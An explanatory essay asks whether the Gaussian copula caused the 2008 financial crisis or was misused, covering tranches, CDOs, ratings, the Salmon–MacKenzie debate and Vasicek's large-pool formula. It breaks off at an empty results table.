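# Did the Gaussian copula cause the 2008 financial crisis, or was it misused?

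## Loan pools, tranches and the losses of 2007 and 2008

The Gaussian copula is a formula that combines the separate default probabilities of many borrowers into one estimate of how likely they are to default together. In the 2000s, banks and credit rating agencies applied it to securities built from pools of loans. Many of those securities lost most of their value in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and people have argued since about whether the formula caused the crisis or was misused. Following that argument requires knowing how these securities divide losses among investors.

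### One pool, three tranches

A bank that has made a loan can keep it and collect the repayments. Alternatively, through securitization, it can sell the loan, together with many others, to a separate legal entity that exists only to hold them. The entity pays for the loans by selling securities to investors, and it passes the borrowers' repayments on to them. In the simplest version, every investor owns an equal share of the pool of loans and bears an equal share of its losses. The securities discussed here divide the losses unequally, into slices called tranches.

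Take a pool of 100 equal loans, and assume for now that a loan in default pays back nothing. The lowest tranche bears the first 5 losses, the middle tranche the next 15, and the top tranche the remaining 80. If 3 borrowers default, investors in the lowest tranche lose three fifths of their money and the other investors lose nothing. If 12 default, the lowest tranche is worthless, the middle tranche has taken 7 of the 15 losses it can bear, and the top tranche still receives everything due to it, because it loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

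These proportions are realistic. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) gives the typical split as 5 percent equity, 15 percent mezzanine and 80 percent senior, to use the market's names. Investors in the lower tranches accept more risk in return for more interest. Equity tranches often returned 15 to 20 percent a year, according to *End-of-the-World Trade*, an essay by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie from the early months of the crisis. Many deals also had a super-senior tranche above the senior one. It would lose money only after all the other tranches had been wiped out.

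### When defaults come together

If each of the 100 loans has a 5 percent chance of defaulting over the next ten years, 5 will default on average. The safety of the top tranche also depends on how likely the loans are to default together, which this average doesn't show.

If the loans fail independently, so that one borrower's default doesn't change the chance of another's, the number of defaults stays close to 5. The top tranche loses money only if 21 or more loans fail, and the chance of that is about one in 48 million. At the other extreme, either all the borrowers default or none do. Each loan is still as risky as before, but there is now a 5 percent chance that all 100 fail and the top tranche loses everything.

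Real borrowers fall in between. Some default because of a private misfortune, such as an illness or a divorce, and others because of conditions they share, such as a recession. A crude model is that nine times out of ten the economy holds up and each loan has a 2 percent chance of defaulting, while one time in ten a downturn raises the chance to 32 percent. The overall chance for each loan is still 5 percent. But in a downturn, about 32 loans now default, and the top tranche bears about 12 of those defaults.

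| How the loans default | Average loss, lowest tranche (5 loans) | Average loss, middle tranche (15 loans) | Average loss, top tranche (80 loans) | Chance that the top tranche loses anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.1 | 0.9 | almost 0 | 1 in 48 million |
| With a shared downturn one time in ten | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | about 1 in 10 |
| All or none | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 1 in 20 |

Every row adds up to 5 loans. Clustering doesn't change the pool's average loss, but it shifts some of that loss from the lowest tranche to the top one. An investor in the lowest tranche therefore gains when defaults cluster, because in most years no loans default and in a terrible year the investor can lose only 5 loans. The economists Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) found the same shift in *The Economics of Structured Finance* when they simulated pools of 100 bonds.

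Default correlation is the name for this tendency of borrowers to default together more often than chance would produce. One common measure compares the probability that two given loans both default, $p_{DD}$, with what independence would imply, where $p_D$ is the probability that either one of them defaults on its own:

$$\frac{p_{DD} - p_D^2}{p_D(1-p_D)}$$

The correlation is 0 for independent loans and 1 for loans that always fail together. In the downturn example it is 0.17, because any two loans both fail 1.06 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent if they were independent. So a fairly low correlation can turn a nearly impossible loss into one with about a one in ten chance of happening.

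It is also hard to observe. Lenders have decades of records on how often single borrowers default, but joint defaults are rare, and MacKenzie judged it "difficult or impossible" to produce a plausible statistical estimate for a pair of companies such as Ford and General Motors. Anyone valuing a tranche had to get the number from a model, and the Gaussian copula became the standard one.

### Mortgage securities, CDOs and credit ratings

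A mortgage-backed security is paid from a pool of home loans and usually has tranches like those above. Before the crisis, many of these pools held subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with damaged credit histories and little money for a down payment.

Buyers judged the tranches largely by their credit ratings. A rating is a letter grade for how likely a security is to make its promised payments, from AAA, the highest, through AA, A and BBB down to C. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower grades are speculative, or junk. Coval and colleagues reproduce the ten-year default rates that one agency, Fitch, used for its corporate bond grades: 0.19 percent for AAA, 3.74 percent for BBB and 10.18 percent for BB+, the highest junk grade. By these rates, the top tranche of the 100-loan pool would easily earn AAA if the loans were independent, but only BB+ with the shared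 downturn.

Investment banks and rating agencies played different roles in these deals. Investment banks such as Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs approved the contents of the pool, drew up the tranches, sold them for a fee, and sometimes kept the highest ones. Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, graded the tranches but did not sell them. The issuer of a security paid the agency for its grade. Ratings mattered because many pension funds and other institutions could buy only highly rated securities, and because capital rules for banks and insurers referred to them.

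The top tranches of mortgage-backed securities sold easily but the lower ones did not, so bankers sold the lower ones to collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO holds a pool of bonds, loans or other securities and sells tranches backed by that pool. In the 1990s, CDOs mostly held corporate debt. An ABS CDO holds tranches of asset-backed securities, which are securities paid from pools of loans. By the mid-2000s, these were mostly the lower tranches of mortgage deals. Bankers pooled them, divided the pool into new tranches, and obtained AAA ratings for most of the new securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined 534 ABS CDOs from 2005 to 2007. On average, 70 percent of the holdings were residential mortgage securities, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs that also depended on housing.

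The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, calculated how much AAA-rated debt the method could produce. The FCIC's *Glossary of Financial Terms* (2010) uses the example of 5,000 subprime mortgages of $150,000 each, or $750 million in total. About 80 percent of the first security, or $600 million, is rated AAA. Repackaging the tranches rated BBB and below into a CDO raises the AAA total to nearly $630 million. Repackaging that CDO's AA and A tranches into another CDO, known as a CDO squared, raises it to nearly $635 million.

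The second layer depends much more on default correlation than the first. Suppose the middle tranches of 100 pools like the one in the example, each with a one-in-ten chance of a downturn, go into a new pool with the same 5, 15 and 80 split. If the downturns are local and independent, the new top tranche takes an appreciable loss only when more than 20 of the 100 pools have a downturn at once, which has a chance of about one in 1,200. If instead a single national downturn hits every pool, all the middle tranches fail together, and the new top tranche has a one-in-ten chance of losing practically everything.

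Assuming that defaulted loans pay nothing is a little too harsh, since a lender can sell the house. If lenders recover half their money, a pool with 32 defaults in a downturn loses the equivalent of 16 loans, and the original top tranche usually escapes losses. But the middle tranche still loses about 11 of its 15 loans, so a national downturn destroys about two thirds of the top tranche in the second layer. Coval and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulations. The senior tranche of a first-generation CDO held most of its value under large changes in the assumptions, while the tranches of a CDO squared could lose heavily after small ones. They add that a CDO made of mortgage-backed securities is in effect a CDO squared, because those securities are already tranches.

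The last instrument is the credit default swap, a contract that pays the buyer if a named borrower or security defaults. The buyer pays a regular premium, as with insurance, but need not own the thing insured. The insurer AIG sold many swaps on CDO tranches, and according to FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, this made the tranches look virtually risk-free to investors. Swaps also allowed banks to build synthetic CDOs, which hold swaps on loans or securities instead of the loans or securities themselves. Creating a synthetic CDO requires no new mortgages, so the total amount bet on a set of mortgages could exceed the value of the mortgages.

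### From falling house prices to autumn 2008

US house prices rose at double-digit annual rates for 27 months in a row, up to early 2006, and peaked in July of that year, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Origins of the Crisis*. By mid-2009 they had fallen by about 30 percent on average (Robert Rich, *The Great Recession*). Subprime borrowers had often relied on refinancing or selling to get out of a loan they could not afford, and falling prices took away both options. The share of subprime mortgages at least 90 days overdue or in foreclosure rose from about 5.6 percent in mid-2005 to over 21 percent in July 2008 (Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults*, 2008).

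The trouble reached lenders first. New Century, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy on April 2, 2007. In June it reached investors in two hedge funds, run by the investment bank Bear Stearns, that had borrowed heavily to buy securities based largely on subprime mortgages. According to a timeline in the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (2012), the bank stopped investors from withdrawing money from one of the funds on June 7 and liquidated both on July 31. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later put the investors' losses at about $1.8 billion. In its complaint against the funds' managers, the SEC (2008) alleged that monthly summaries had highlighted direct subprime exposure of 6 to 8 percent, when total exposure, including indirect holdings, was around 60 percent.

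Rating agencies downgraded more than 8,000 mortgage-related and similar securities in 2007, eight times as many as the year before, and almost 40,000 in the first three quarters of 2008, according to the FDIC. Market prices fell even further than the ratings. An index of 20 BBB-rated securities made from recent subprime loans had traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar. Coval and colleagues report that it had fallen to roughly 5 cents by August 2008.

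From the third quarter of 2007, large banks announced write-downs, or cuts in the recorded value of these assets. Accounting rules tied many of those values to market prices, so a bank could report a large loss on a tranche before the underlying mortgages had cost it any cash. Some firms objected that the prices reflected forced sales more than the securities' worth. Benmelech and Dlugosz count about $520 billion of write-downs at financial institutions worldwide by early 2009, and attribute 42 percent of that to ABS CDOs.

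Write-downs frightened banks' lenders. Much of the financial system relied on loans that lenders renewed every few days or weeks, often with mortgage securities as collateral. In August 2007 investors started to pull back from that market. In March 2008 Bear Stearns lost its access to this funding within days, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy it.

The crisis was at its worst in the autumn of 2008. On September 7 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that bought and guaranteed American mortgages. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the next day the Federal Reserve stepped in to support AIG. The American economy had been in recession since December 2007. By the time the recession ended in June 2009, output had fallen 4.3 percent, then the largest drop since the Second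 World War. Unemployment kept rising until October 2009, when it reached 10 percent.

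## The accusation, the defence, and what "cause" and "misuse" mean

In February 2009, five months after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, *Wired* magazine ran a cover story on the Gaussian copula under the headline "The Formula that Killed Wall Street". *Recipe for Disaster*, by the journalist Felix Salmon (2009), traced the formula to a 2000 paper by David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training. Salmon predicted that the formula would "go down in history as instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the crisis.

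### Salmon's argument

Salmon tells a story and doesn't set out a formal argument, but the accusation rests on four premises:

1. Nearly everyone in the market adopted the formula.
2. The formula put the chance of many borrowers defaulting together too low.
3. That low estimate allowed banks to sell vast amounts of supposedly safe securities.
4. When those securities failed, the losses broke the banks.

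To support the first premise, Salmon lists bond investors, Wall Street banks, rating agencies and regulators among the formula's users. His strongest evidence comes from Darrell Duffie, a Stanford finance professor who had served on an advisory committee at Moody's. Duffie told Salmon that "the corporate CDO world relied almost exclusively on this copula-based correlation model". But the worst losses came from ABS CDOs, not corporate CDOs. Salmon writes that the formula was used to price hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of CDOs filled with mortgages, but he gives no source.

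The second premise combines two complaints. One is that the formula uses a single constant, the correlation parameter, to describe how strongly defaults move together, although real relationships change. Paul Wilmott, a consultant in quantitative finance, gave Salmon the example of two makers of trainers. Their share prices rise together while the market grows, move apart when one firm takes the other's customers, and fall together when people stop buying trainers. The other complaint is about data. Salmon says that users estimated correlation from the prices of credit default swaps, which had existed for less than a decade, and that house prices had soared throughout that time. Only the first complaint is strictly about the formula, because a different formula could have given an equally reassuring answer with data from the same good years.

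Salmon supports the third premise with the growth of two markets. The CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006, and outstanding credit default swaps rose from $920 billion at the end of 2001 to more than $62 trillion at the end of 2007. These markets might have grown for other reasons, so the figures prove little by themselves. The mechanism Salmon proposes is that an agency with a correlation number could produce a rating without puzzling over the securities in the pool. Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, told Salmon that if the agencies had allowed for falling house prices, "they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO". But his claim concerns an assumption about house prices, and an agency could have put a much harsher assumption into the same formula.

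Salmon spends the least space on the fourth premise. Benmelech and Dlugosz's count of the write-downs on ABS CDOs supports part of it but does not explain how those losses led to a run on the whole banking system.

### What Salmon conceded, and how the story spread

Much of the later defence is already in Salmon's article. Wilmott had written in 1998 that correlations between financial quantities were "notoriously unstable". Investment banks regularly asked Duffie to explain the formula, and each time he warned them that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. According to Salmon, banks dismissed such warnings partly because the managers with the power to stop didn't understand the arguments, and partly because they were making too much money. In 2005, an article in The Wall Street Journal quoted Li as saying that very few people understood the essence of the model. It also warned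 that investors who didn't fully appreciate the risks of credit derivatives could trigger "a cascade of losses". Gilkes told Salmon that Li couldn't be blamed, and Salmon's article blames the bankers who misinterpreted the model. It adds that the real danger arose because every trader used the model.

The headline is therefore harsher than the article. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spears attribute the line about killing Wall Street to *Wired*'s editors. Wilmott did not object to the reporting, and confirmed in a blog post, *Copulas and Cults*, that Salmon had quoted him accurately.

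Other writers repeated the accusation in a simpler form. A reviewer for the Columbia Journalism Review praised the article and summarised it as the story of how Li's paper allowed mortgage securitization to explode. In April 2009 a contributor to a forum run by INFORMS, an operations research society, wrote in *Did Faulty Mathematical Models Cause the Financial Fiasco?* that the formula had priced mortgage-backed securities themselves. Salmon had said this only of the CDOs built from them.

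The *Financial Times* published its own version, Sam Jones's "Of couples and copulas: the formula that felled Wall St", on April 24, 2009. In passages reproduced by the blog The Economic Populist, Jones describes how Li borrowed from actuarial work on "broken-heart syndrome", the tendency of people to die soon after losing a spouse, and applied the idea to companies. Donnelly and Embrechts point out that Salmon accepts that people had known the model's faults for some time, while Jones asks why nobody noticed its Achilles' heel. Salmon's version is the more serious charge against the users, since ignoring a known fault is worse than overlooking a hidden one. *The Economist* published "In defense of the Gaussian Copula" five days after Jones's article, according to *Copulas in Finance*, a web page that lists the contributions to the debate.

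Salmon's article won the American Statistical Association's award for statistical reporting for 2010, and the statistics magazine *Significance* reprinted it in February 2012. The reprint, *The formula that killed Wall Street*, kept the headline and almost the same text, but its new introduction blamed the formula's users instead of the formula. *Wired* had introduced the article with quants, the people who build mathematical models for financial firms, whose methods made money until one of those methods "devastated the global economy". The introduction in *Significance* said that the formula was "misunderstood and misused", and that the quants and their managers had built a bubble out of laziness and greed.

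### The Turner Review and the mathematicians

In March 2009 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, published *The Turner Review*, an account of the crisis by its chairman, Adair Turner. The chapter on what went wrong has a section headed "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". Critics and defenders of financial mathematics both seized on the phrase, but the section was a small part of Turner's case, taking up at most a page alongside others on the growth of the financial sector and rising debt. A news story in *Risk*, *Turner report published*, lists the underlying causes Turner identified: imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and weak rules on banks' capital and liquidity. Turner saw an exaggerated faith in self-correcting markets behind all of them.

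Turner's remedy helps to explain the heading. The CFO's *Bank regulation by the numbers* summarises it as the view that sophisticated maths at the level of the firm cannot deal with many risks, so regulation has to constrain them. A better copula would not have met this objection, because Turner was criticising the idea that each bank could keep the system safe by calculating its own risks.

David Wallace, chair of the Council for the Mathematical Sciences, replied on behalf of several British professors. Donnelly and Embrechts report that he objected to a "possible interpretation" of the heading, that mathematics itself had done harm in the City of London. He agreed that people needed to understand better what models are for.

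Donnelly and Embrechts go further and call the criticism of the formula "entirely unjustified". They think banks should rely on sophisticated mathematics and had too often relied on unsophisticated mathematics. At worst, they write, a misuse of mathematics "partly contributed" to the crisis. Yet they also judge the Gaussian copula too simple for CDOs, and say it fails to capture the main features of what it is supposed to model. They can hold both views because they separate the mathematics of copulas, which is correct, from the decision to apply this copula to CDOs. That distinction is a better defence of the mathematics than of the formula, because if every bad application counts as misuse, no formula could ever be at fault. They don't put all the blame on users, though. They think practitioners have a duty to know the assumptions behind their models, and academics have a duty to state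 those assumptions more forcefully.

The mathematician L.C.G. Rogers, whom they quote, argued more specifically that the banking industry had "abused" mathematics. His complaint was about calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches market prices or past data. Suppose the market price of a tranche is far too high. A quant told to fit the market adjusts the correlation parameter until the model gives that price. A manager may then take the match as evidence that the price is right, even though the quant adjusted the model to produce it.

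Rogers and Salmon therefore disagree about which was the cause and which the effect. Salmon argues that a faulty formula made tranches look safe and so raised their prices, while Rogers argues that the prices were already wrong and the formula made them look scientific. Both could have happened in turn, but what Rogers describes would happen with any model flexible enough to fit a wrong price.

### The organisations around the model

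Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears offer a different defence in *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), based on 114 interviews, 29 of them with quants. They reject the idea of the "model dope", a user who believes whatever the model puts out. They argue that Gaussian copula models "did not have unitary, intrinsic effects", and that the models' effects depended on the organisations that used them.

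MacKenzie and Spears rely mainly on a comparison between the trading departments of investment banks and the rating agencies, which both used models from the same family. Traders lost a great deal on corporate CDOs and related contracts, but a global bank can survive losses of around a billion dollars. The losses that threatened banks, in the tens of billions, came from ABS CDOs, which the rating agencies had assessed with the model. MacKenzie and Spears call the agencies the "critical path" by which the formula came to be involved in the crisis. They think Salmon was "quite wrong" to focus on Li, because the agencies had only partly moved to Li's version by the time of the crisis. They think it mattered far more that the agencies split the analysis of mortgage securities and CDOs between separate groups, estimated default probabilities from data on good years, and treated ABS CDOs almost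 like corporate ones.

The comparison shows that the formula alone wasn't enough to produce a catastrophe, but not that the catastrophe could have happened without it. The formula could be harmless in one setting and still help cause a disaster in another. The two settings also differed in the type of debt as well as in organisation, since the traders mostly dealt in company debt and the agencies were rating mortgage debt. The third factor MacKenzie and Spears list partly concerns the model itself, because treating ABS CDOs like corporate ones meant giving the correlation parameter a similar value.

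An earlier version of this work came out in June 2012 and drew two quick replies. In a passage quoted in The Economic Populist's *The Copious Copula Blame Game*, Salmon stood by the accusation, calling the formula "invidious" and saying that it "did cause enormous losses all over the world". But Salmon now also blamed value-at-risk, a measure that many banks used to limit their risks. At the 99 percent level, value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only one time in a hundred. A security with a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything therefore has, on its own, a value-at-risk of zero. Salmon called the combination "lethal" because value-at-risk let banks ignore rare, enormous losses, while the copula did "a magnificent job" of maximising them.

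Lisa Pollack of FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*'s markets blog, sided with the sociologists on a point of fact. Pollack replied that bankers hadn't used the formula to create ABS CDOs or the mortgage securities inside them, according to Yves Smith, editor of the blog Naked Capitalism, in an introduction to O'Neil's *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*. Smith added that the derivatives industry's trade association published a standard contract for swaps on asset-backed securities only in June 2005, when ABS CDOs were already well established. Before then, no standard market in such swaps existed from which anyone could have inferred the correlation between mortgage securities. This counts against the part of Salmon's second premise that deals with data.

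The writer at The Economic Populist objected that the formula did have a role in ABS CDOs, and quoted MacKenzie and Spears in support. MacKenzie and Spears report that from late 2001 the agencies increasingly rated ABS CDOs with models in the Gaussian copula family, though these were usually simpler than Li's and covered a single fixed period. Much of the disagreement is about what "Gaussian copula" means. Li's version, fitted to swap prices, had little to do with ABS CDO ratings, but the agencies did rely on the Gaussian copula if the term covers any formula that joins separate default probabilities using the dependence pattern of the multivariate normal distribution. The broader meaning is fairer for testing the accusation, because Salmon's complaint about a single constant correlation applies to the simpler models too.

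### Three senses of "cause"

A formula can cause a crisis because people misuse it, as the editors of *Significance* suggested, so "cause" and "misuse" can both be true. That leaves two questions, and the first is what kind of cause the formula is supposed to have been.

The most demanding sense is that without the formula there would have been no crisis. Let $L$ be the losses that banks actually suffered, $L_0$ the losses they would have suffered without the formula, and $T$ the smallest loss that would have set off a crisis. The claim is then

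$$L_0 < T \le L.$$

The *Wired* headline needs something like this to be true. A weaker claim is that the crisis would have come anyway but the formula made it larger:

$$T \le L_0 < L.$$

Donnelly and Embrechts's phrase "partly contributed" is compatible with this. The inequalities show what each side has to estimate, but they are a simplification. The damage also depended on which firms held the losses and how those firms had borrowed.

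In the third sense, the formula was the channel through which other causes worked. A burglar who leaves a house by the front door might have left by the back door with the same silver if the front door had been locked. Bankers' pursuit of fees and investors' demand for AAA securities may have worked through the formula, but could have operated by another route without it. In that case $L_0$ might equal $L$, and the formula would still be part of a true account of what happened. If there was no other route, the channel was also a necessary cause. MacKenzie and Spears's "critical path" is a claim about a channel and doesn't settle whether another route existed.

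All three senses depend on what "without the formula" means. Agencies might have refused to rate ABS CDOs at all, kept the formula with a much higher correlation, used another formula with the same optimistic data, or relied on rules of thumb. $L_0$ could be very different in each case. Gilkes's remark about falling house prices, for example, describes a case with a harsher assumption but possibly still the Gaussian copula.

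The effect also needs defining. Salmon claimed in 2012 that the formula caused enormous losses, which is easier to support than the headline because the formula could have caused most of the losses on CDOs without causing the bank runs or the recession.

### Three tests of misuse

In 2012 the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, a former quant, asked who is responsible when a quant says openly that a model is only a sketch, but better than nothing, and the bank ignores the warning and bets everything on the model. In her experience, quants rarely have any power over how a bank uses their models, which makes them convenient people to blame afterwards. She doesn't excuse them entirely, and says that few spoke up, partly because banks paid them so well. Three tests make it easier to judge whether a model was misused.

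One test of misuse is whether the user broke a stated limit. The record can show who stated the limit, when, and whether the user heard it. A bank that listened to Duffie and then valued its CDOs with the formula broke a limit it had heard directly from an expert. But the test is a poor guide in two situations. If nobody states any limits, no user can fail it, however reckless. And if the limits rule out nearly everything people want a tool for, breaking them is as much evidence about the tool as about the user. Duffie warned against using the formula for either valuation or risk management, which left banks with few uses for it.

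**Would a competent user have avoided the error?** If careful analysts, using the information available in 2005, could have applied the Gaussian copula to ABS CDOs and reached sensible answers, the people who didn't are at fault. If careful analysts would also have gone wrong, the fault lies with the formula or the data. Competence is hard to define here because, as the Economic Populist's writer observed, engineers have standards bodies and safety tests, while people who build derivatives models have nothing equivalent. The test also has to assume an honest user, because more skill would only have helped a dishonest one exploit the rating agencies' models. MacKenzie and Spears describe bankers who understood those models well enough to do this.

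**Would the same people have done the same with another model?** This question changes the formula but keeps the people's incentives fixed. Rogers's argument implies that the answer is yes for any model that quants fit to market prices. Salmon's first complaint, that the formula reduced everything to a single number, implies that a richer model would have done better. Evidence could come from firms that used different models on similar securities, or from what happened when a rating agency changed its method. The answer again depends on the substitute, because a cruder model might have made users more cautious, and a more elaborate one might have given them more parameters to adjust until they got the rating they wanted.

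The same decision can count as misuse under one test and not under another. A rating analyst might have broken no stated limit and still have made an error that a competent colleague would have caught. The result can also differ between groups of users, because traders, rating analysts and bank regulators used the formula for different purposes and had heard different warnings about it.

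## How the Gaussian copula turns separate default risks into one number

To value a tranche, an analyst estimates how likely each borrower is to default, then calculates the chance that losses on the whole pool will reach the tranche. The Gaussian copula does this calculation with one additional number, the correlation parameter ρ. Looking at the calculation in detail helps in judging whether the formula was at fault or only the people who chose ρ.

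### Vasicek, J.P. Morgan and Li

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, built the first version of the model. In a companion to their article on trading desks and rating agencies, MacKenzie and Spears describe how he joined a new firm, Diversified Corporate Loans, in 1983. Many banks had lent too heavily to one region or industry, and the firm invited them to swap some of their loans for shares in a larger pool. The banks weren't interested, but to set fair terms for a swap, Vasicek had to work out how often many companies would default together.

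The economist Robert Merton had already modeled the default of a single company in 1974. In his model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the debts fall due. Vasicek needed to link the assets of many companies and had almost no data on how they moved together, so he chose the most familiar tool, the multivariate normal distribution. In this distribution, every variable follows a bell curve and a table of correlations sets how the variables move together.

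Vasicek wrote a memo on loan pools of any size in February 1987. In August 1991 he added a much simpler formula for very large pools in a two-page note, *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution*, where he described the result as "a highly skewed distribution" (Vasicek, 1991). The note was a confidential document of his next firm, KMV, but photocopies of the derivation circulated, and David X. Li remembers seeing one.

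The idea reached a wider public in 1997, when the bank J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, a system for measuring the risk of a portfolio of loans and bonds. J.P. Morgan's *CreditMetrics Technical Document* (1997) acknowledges that work with KMV "greatly influenced" its treatment of portfolios. J.P. Morgan dropped Vasicek's short formula because it implausibly assumed that every company had the same chance of default. Instead, a computer drew correlated normal random numbers for all the borrowers, counted the defaults, and repeated this many thousands of times. Users could enter default probabilities from any source, including credit ratings and their own judgement. J.P. Morgan estimated correlations from stock market indices for different countries and industries, because joint defaults were too rare to measure well.

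Both versions covered one fixed period and showed whether a borrower would default in it, but not when. Li wanted to value contracts whose value depended on the date of default. His solution came from actuarial work. At the University of Manitoba he had taught alongside the actuary Jacques Carriere, who was studying pensions that keep paying a surviving spouse. Insurers usually assumed that the deaths of a husband and wife were independent. Carriere and two colleagues, Jed Frees and Emiliano Valdez, used a copula to allow for broken-heart syndrome, in which one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying, and found that this cut the value of such a pension by about 5 percent.

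*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) treats a company's default like a death. The first step is to draw up a credit curve for each company, which gives its chance of default in each future year if it has survived until then. Li's example uses Moody's records for companies rated B, a low junk grade. Of these, 7.27 percent defaulted within one year and 13.87 percent within two, so 6.60 percent defaulted in the second year, or 7.12 percent of those that survived the first. In practice, Li prefers to derive the curve from the market prices of a company's bonds. He argues that a trading desk's profit depends on current prices, and that rating agencies reacted far more slowly than markets to the Asian crisis of the late 1990s.

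The second step joins the curves. In the lecture slides *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling*, Li (2023) points out that this approach builds each curve independently of the others and of the rest of the market. The copula is therefore the model's only source of information about borrowers defaulting together.

### Sklar's theorem

The mathematics behind this step dates from 1959, when Abe Sklar proved a theorem about joint probabilities. Let $T_i$ be the time until borrower $i$ defaults, and let $F_i(t)$ be the probability that this happens by time $t$. The theorem concerns formulas of the form

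$$P(T_1 \le t_1, \dots, T_n \le t_n) = C\big(F_1(t_1), \dots, F_n(t_n)\big).$$

The function $C$, called the copula, takes the separate probabilities and returns the probability that all the events happen together. Sklar showed that every joint distribution has this form, and that $C$ is unique if the separate distributions are continuous. Conversely, combining any set of separate distributions with any copula gives a valid joint distribution.

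Any copula can be combined with the same separate default risks, so an analyst can estimate those risks first and choose the dependence afterwards. This is convenient, but it also means that the separate risks can't be used to determine which copula is right. Li acknowledged this when he wrote that the problem of finding the joint distribution "has no unique solution".

Two loans, each with a 2 percent chance of default, show how much depends on the choice. If they are independent, the copula is $C(u,v) = uv$, and the chance that both default is 0.04 percent. If they always fail together, it is $C(u,v) = \min(u,v)$, and the chance is 2 percent. The Gaussian copula covers the range in between:

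$$C(u,v) = N_2\big(N^{-1}(u),\, N^{-1}(v);\, \rho\big).$$

Here $N^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve, and $N_2$ is the joint distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. When ρ is 0.3, both loans default 0.17 percent of the time, about four times as often as they would if they were independent.

Li's paper presents other copulas too. He used the Gaussian in his examples after showing that CreditMetrics already amounted to a Gaussian copula, even though J.P. Morgan had not used the term. MacKenzie and Spears think the Gaussian became the usual choice for those who followed Li because of this link to an established system and because there was ready-made software for drawing correlated normal numbers.

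One of Li's examples is a contract that pays one dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. Each company has roughly a 10 percent chance of defaulting per year. With those individual risks held fixed, the contract is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent but only 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, because five companies that always default together offer no more chances of a payout than one.

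### One common factor

Most users simplified the model further, as Vasicek had done, by assuming that borrowers are linked only through a shared influence. Each borrower $i$ has a value

$$V_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $Z$ is common to all borrowers and $\varepsilon_i$ belongs to borrower $i$ alone. All of these are independent standard normal variables. $Z$ is often read as the state of the economy, and $\varepsilon_i$ as the borrower's private luck. The square roots make the variance of $V_i$ equal to $\rho + (1-\rho) = 1$, so that $V_i$ is also a standard normal variable. They also make the correlation between any two borrowers' values equal to ρ.

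A borrower defaults if $V_i$ falls below a threshold. Setting the threshold at $N^{-1}(p)$ gives each borrower a default probability of $p$. For a 2 percent chance of default, the threshold is −2.05.

The correlation parameter, ρ, measures how the underlying values move together. It differs from default correlation, which was defined earlier from the chance that two loans both default and is usually much lower. Two loans that each have a 2 percent default probability have a default correlation of 0.065 when ρ is 0.3. In the earlier example of a pool with a shared downturn, the loans had a 5 percent default probability and a default correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Default correlation also depends on the length of the period. In one of Li's examples, with ρ fixed at 0.1, default correlation rises from 0.021 over six months to 0.038 over a year.

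The common factor makes the calculation much easier. Suppose that $Z$ takes a particular value $z$. Borrower $i$ then defaults if

$$\varepsilon_i < \frac{N^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}},$$

and since $\varepsilon_i$ is a standard normal variable, the chance of this is

$$p(z) = N\!\left(\frac{N^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

This is the conditional default probability, the chance of default given the state of the economy. If $p$ = 2 percent and ρ = 0.3, each loan has a 0.7 percent chance of defaulting in an average economy, where $z = 0$. The chance rises to 12.6 percent at $z = -2$ and 31 percent at $z = -3$. $Z$ falls below those levels about one time in 44 and one time in 740, respectively. With ρ at 0.1, the same three probabilities are 1.5, 6.7 and 12 percent, so a bad economy raises the chance of default much less.

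### The large-pool formula

Once $Z$ is fixed, only private luck remains, so the borrowers default independently of each other. In a pool of thousands of loans, private luck averages out, and the share of loans that default, $L$, is almost exactly $p(Z)$, which depends only on the state of the economy.

The chance that more than a share $x$ of the loans default is therefore the chance that $p(Z)$ is greater than $x$. Applying $N^{-1}$ to both sides and rearranging turns this into a condition on $Z$:

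$$Z < \frac{N^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{1-\rho}\,N^{-1}(x)}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Since $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the probability of this is

$$P(L > x) = 1 - N\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}\,N^{-1}(x) - N^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

This is the formula from Vasicek's 1991 note, and it has only two inputs besides the size of the loss. In the 100-loan pool described earlier, the top tranche loses money if more than 20 percent of the loans default. Suppose that each loan has a 2 percent chance of default, which MacKenzie and Spears give as a typical estimate for a company rated around BBB over five years. For ρ = 0.3, the fraction in the formula is

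$$\frac{0.837 \times (-0.842) + 2.054}{0.548} = 2.46,$$

and a standard normal variable exceeds 2.46 about 0.69 percent of the time. The next table gives the results for this and two other values of ρ.

| ρ | Default correlation | Median loss | Chance of losing over 10% of loans | Over 20% | Over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
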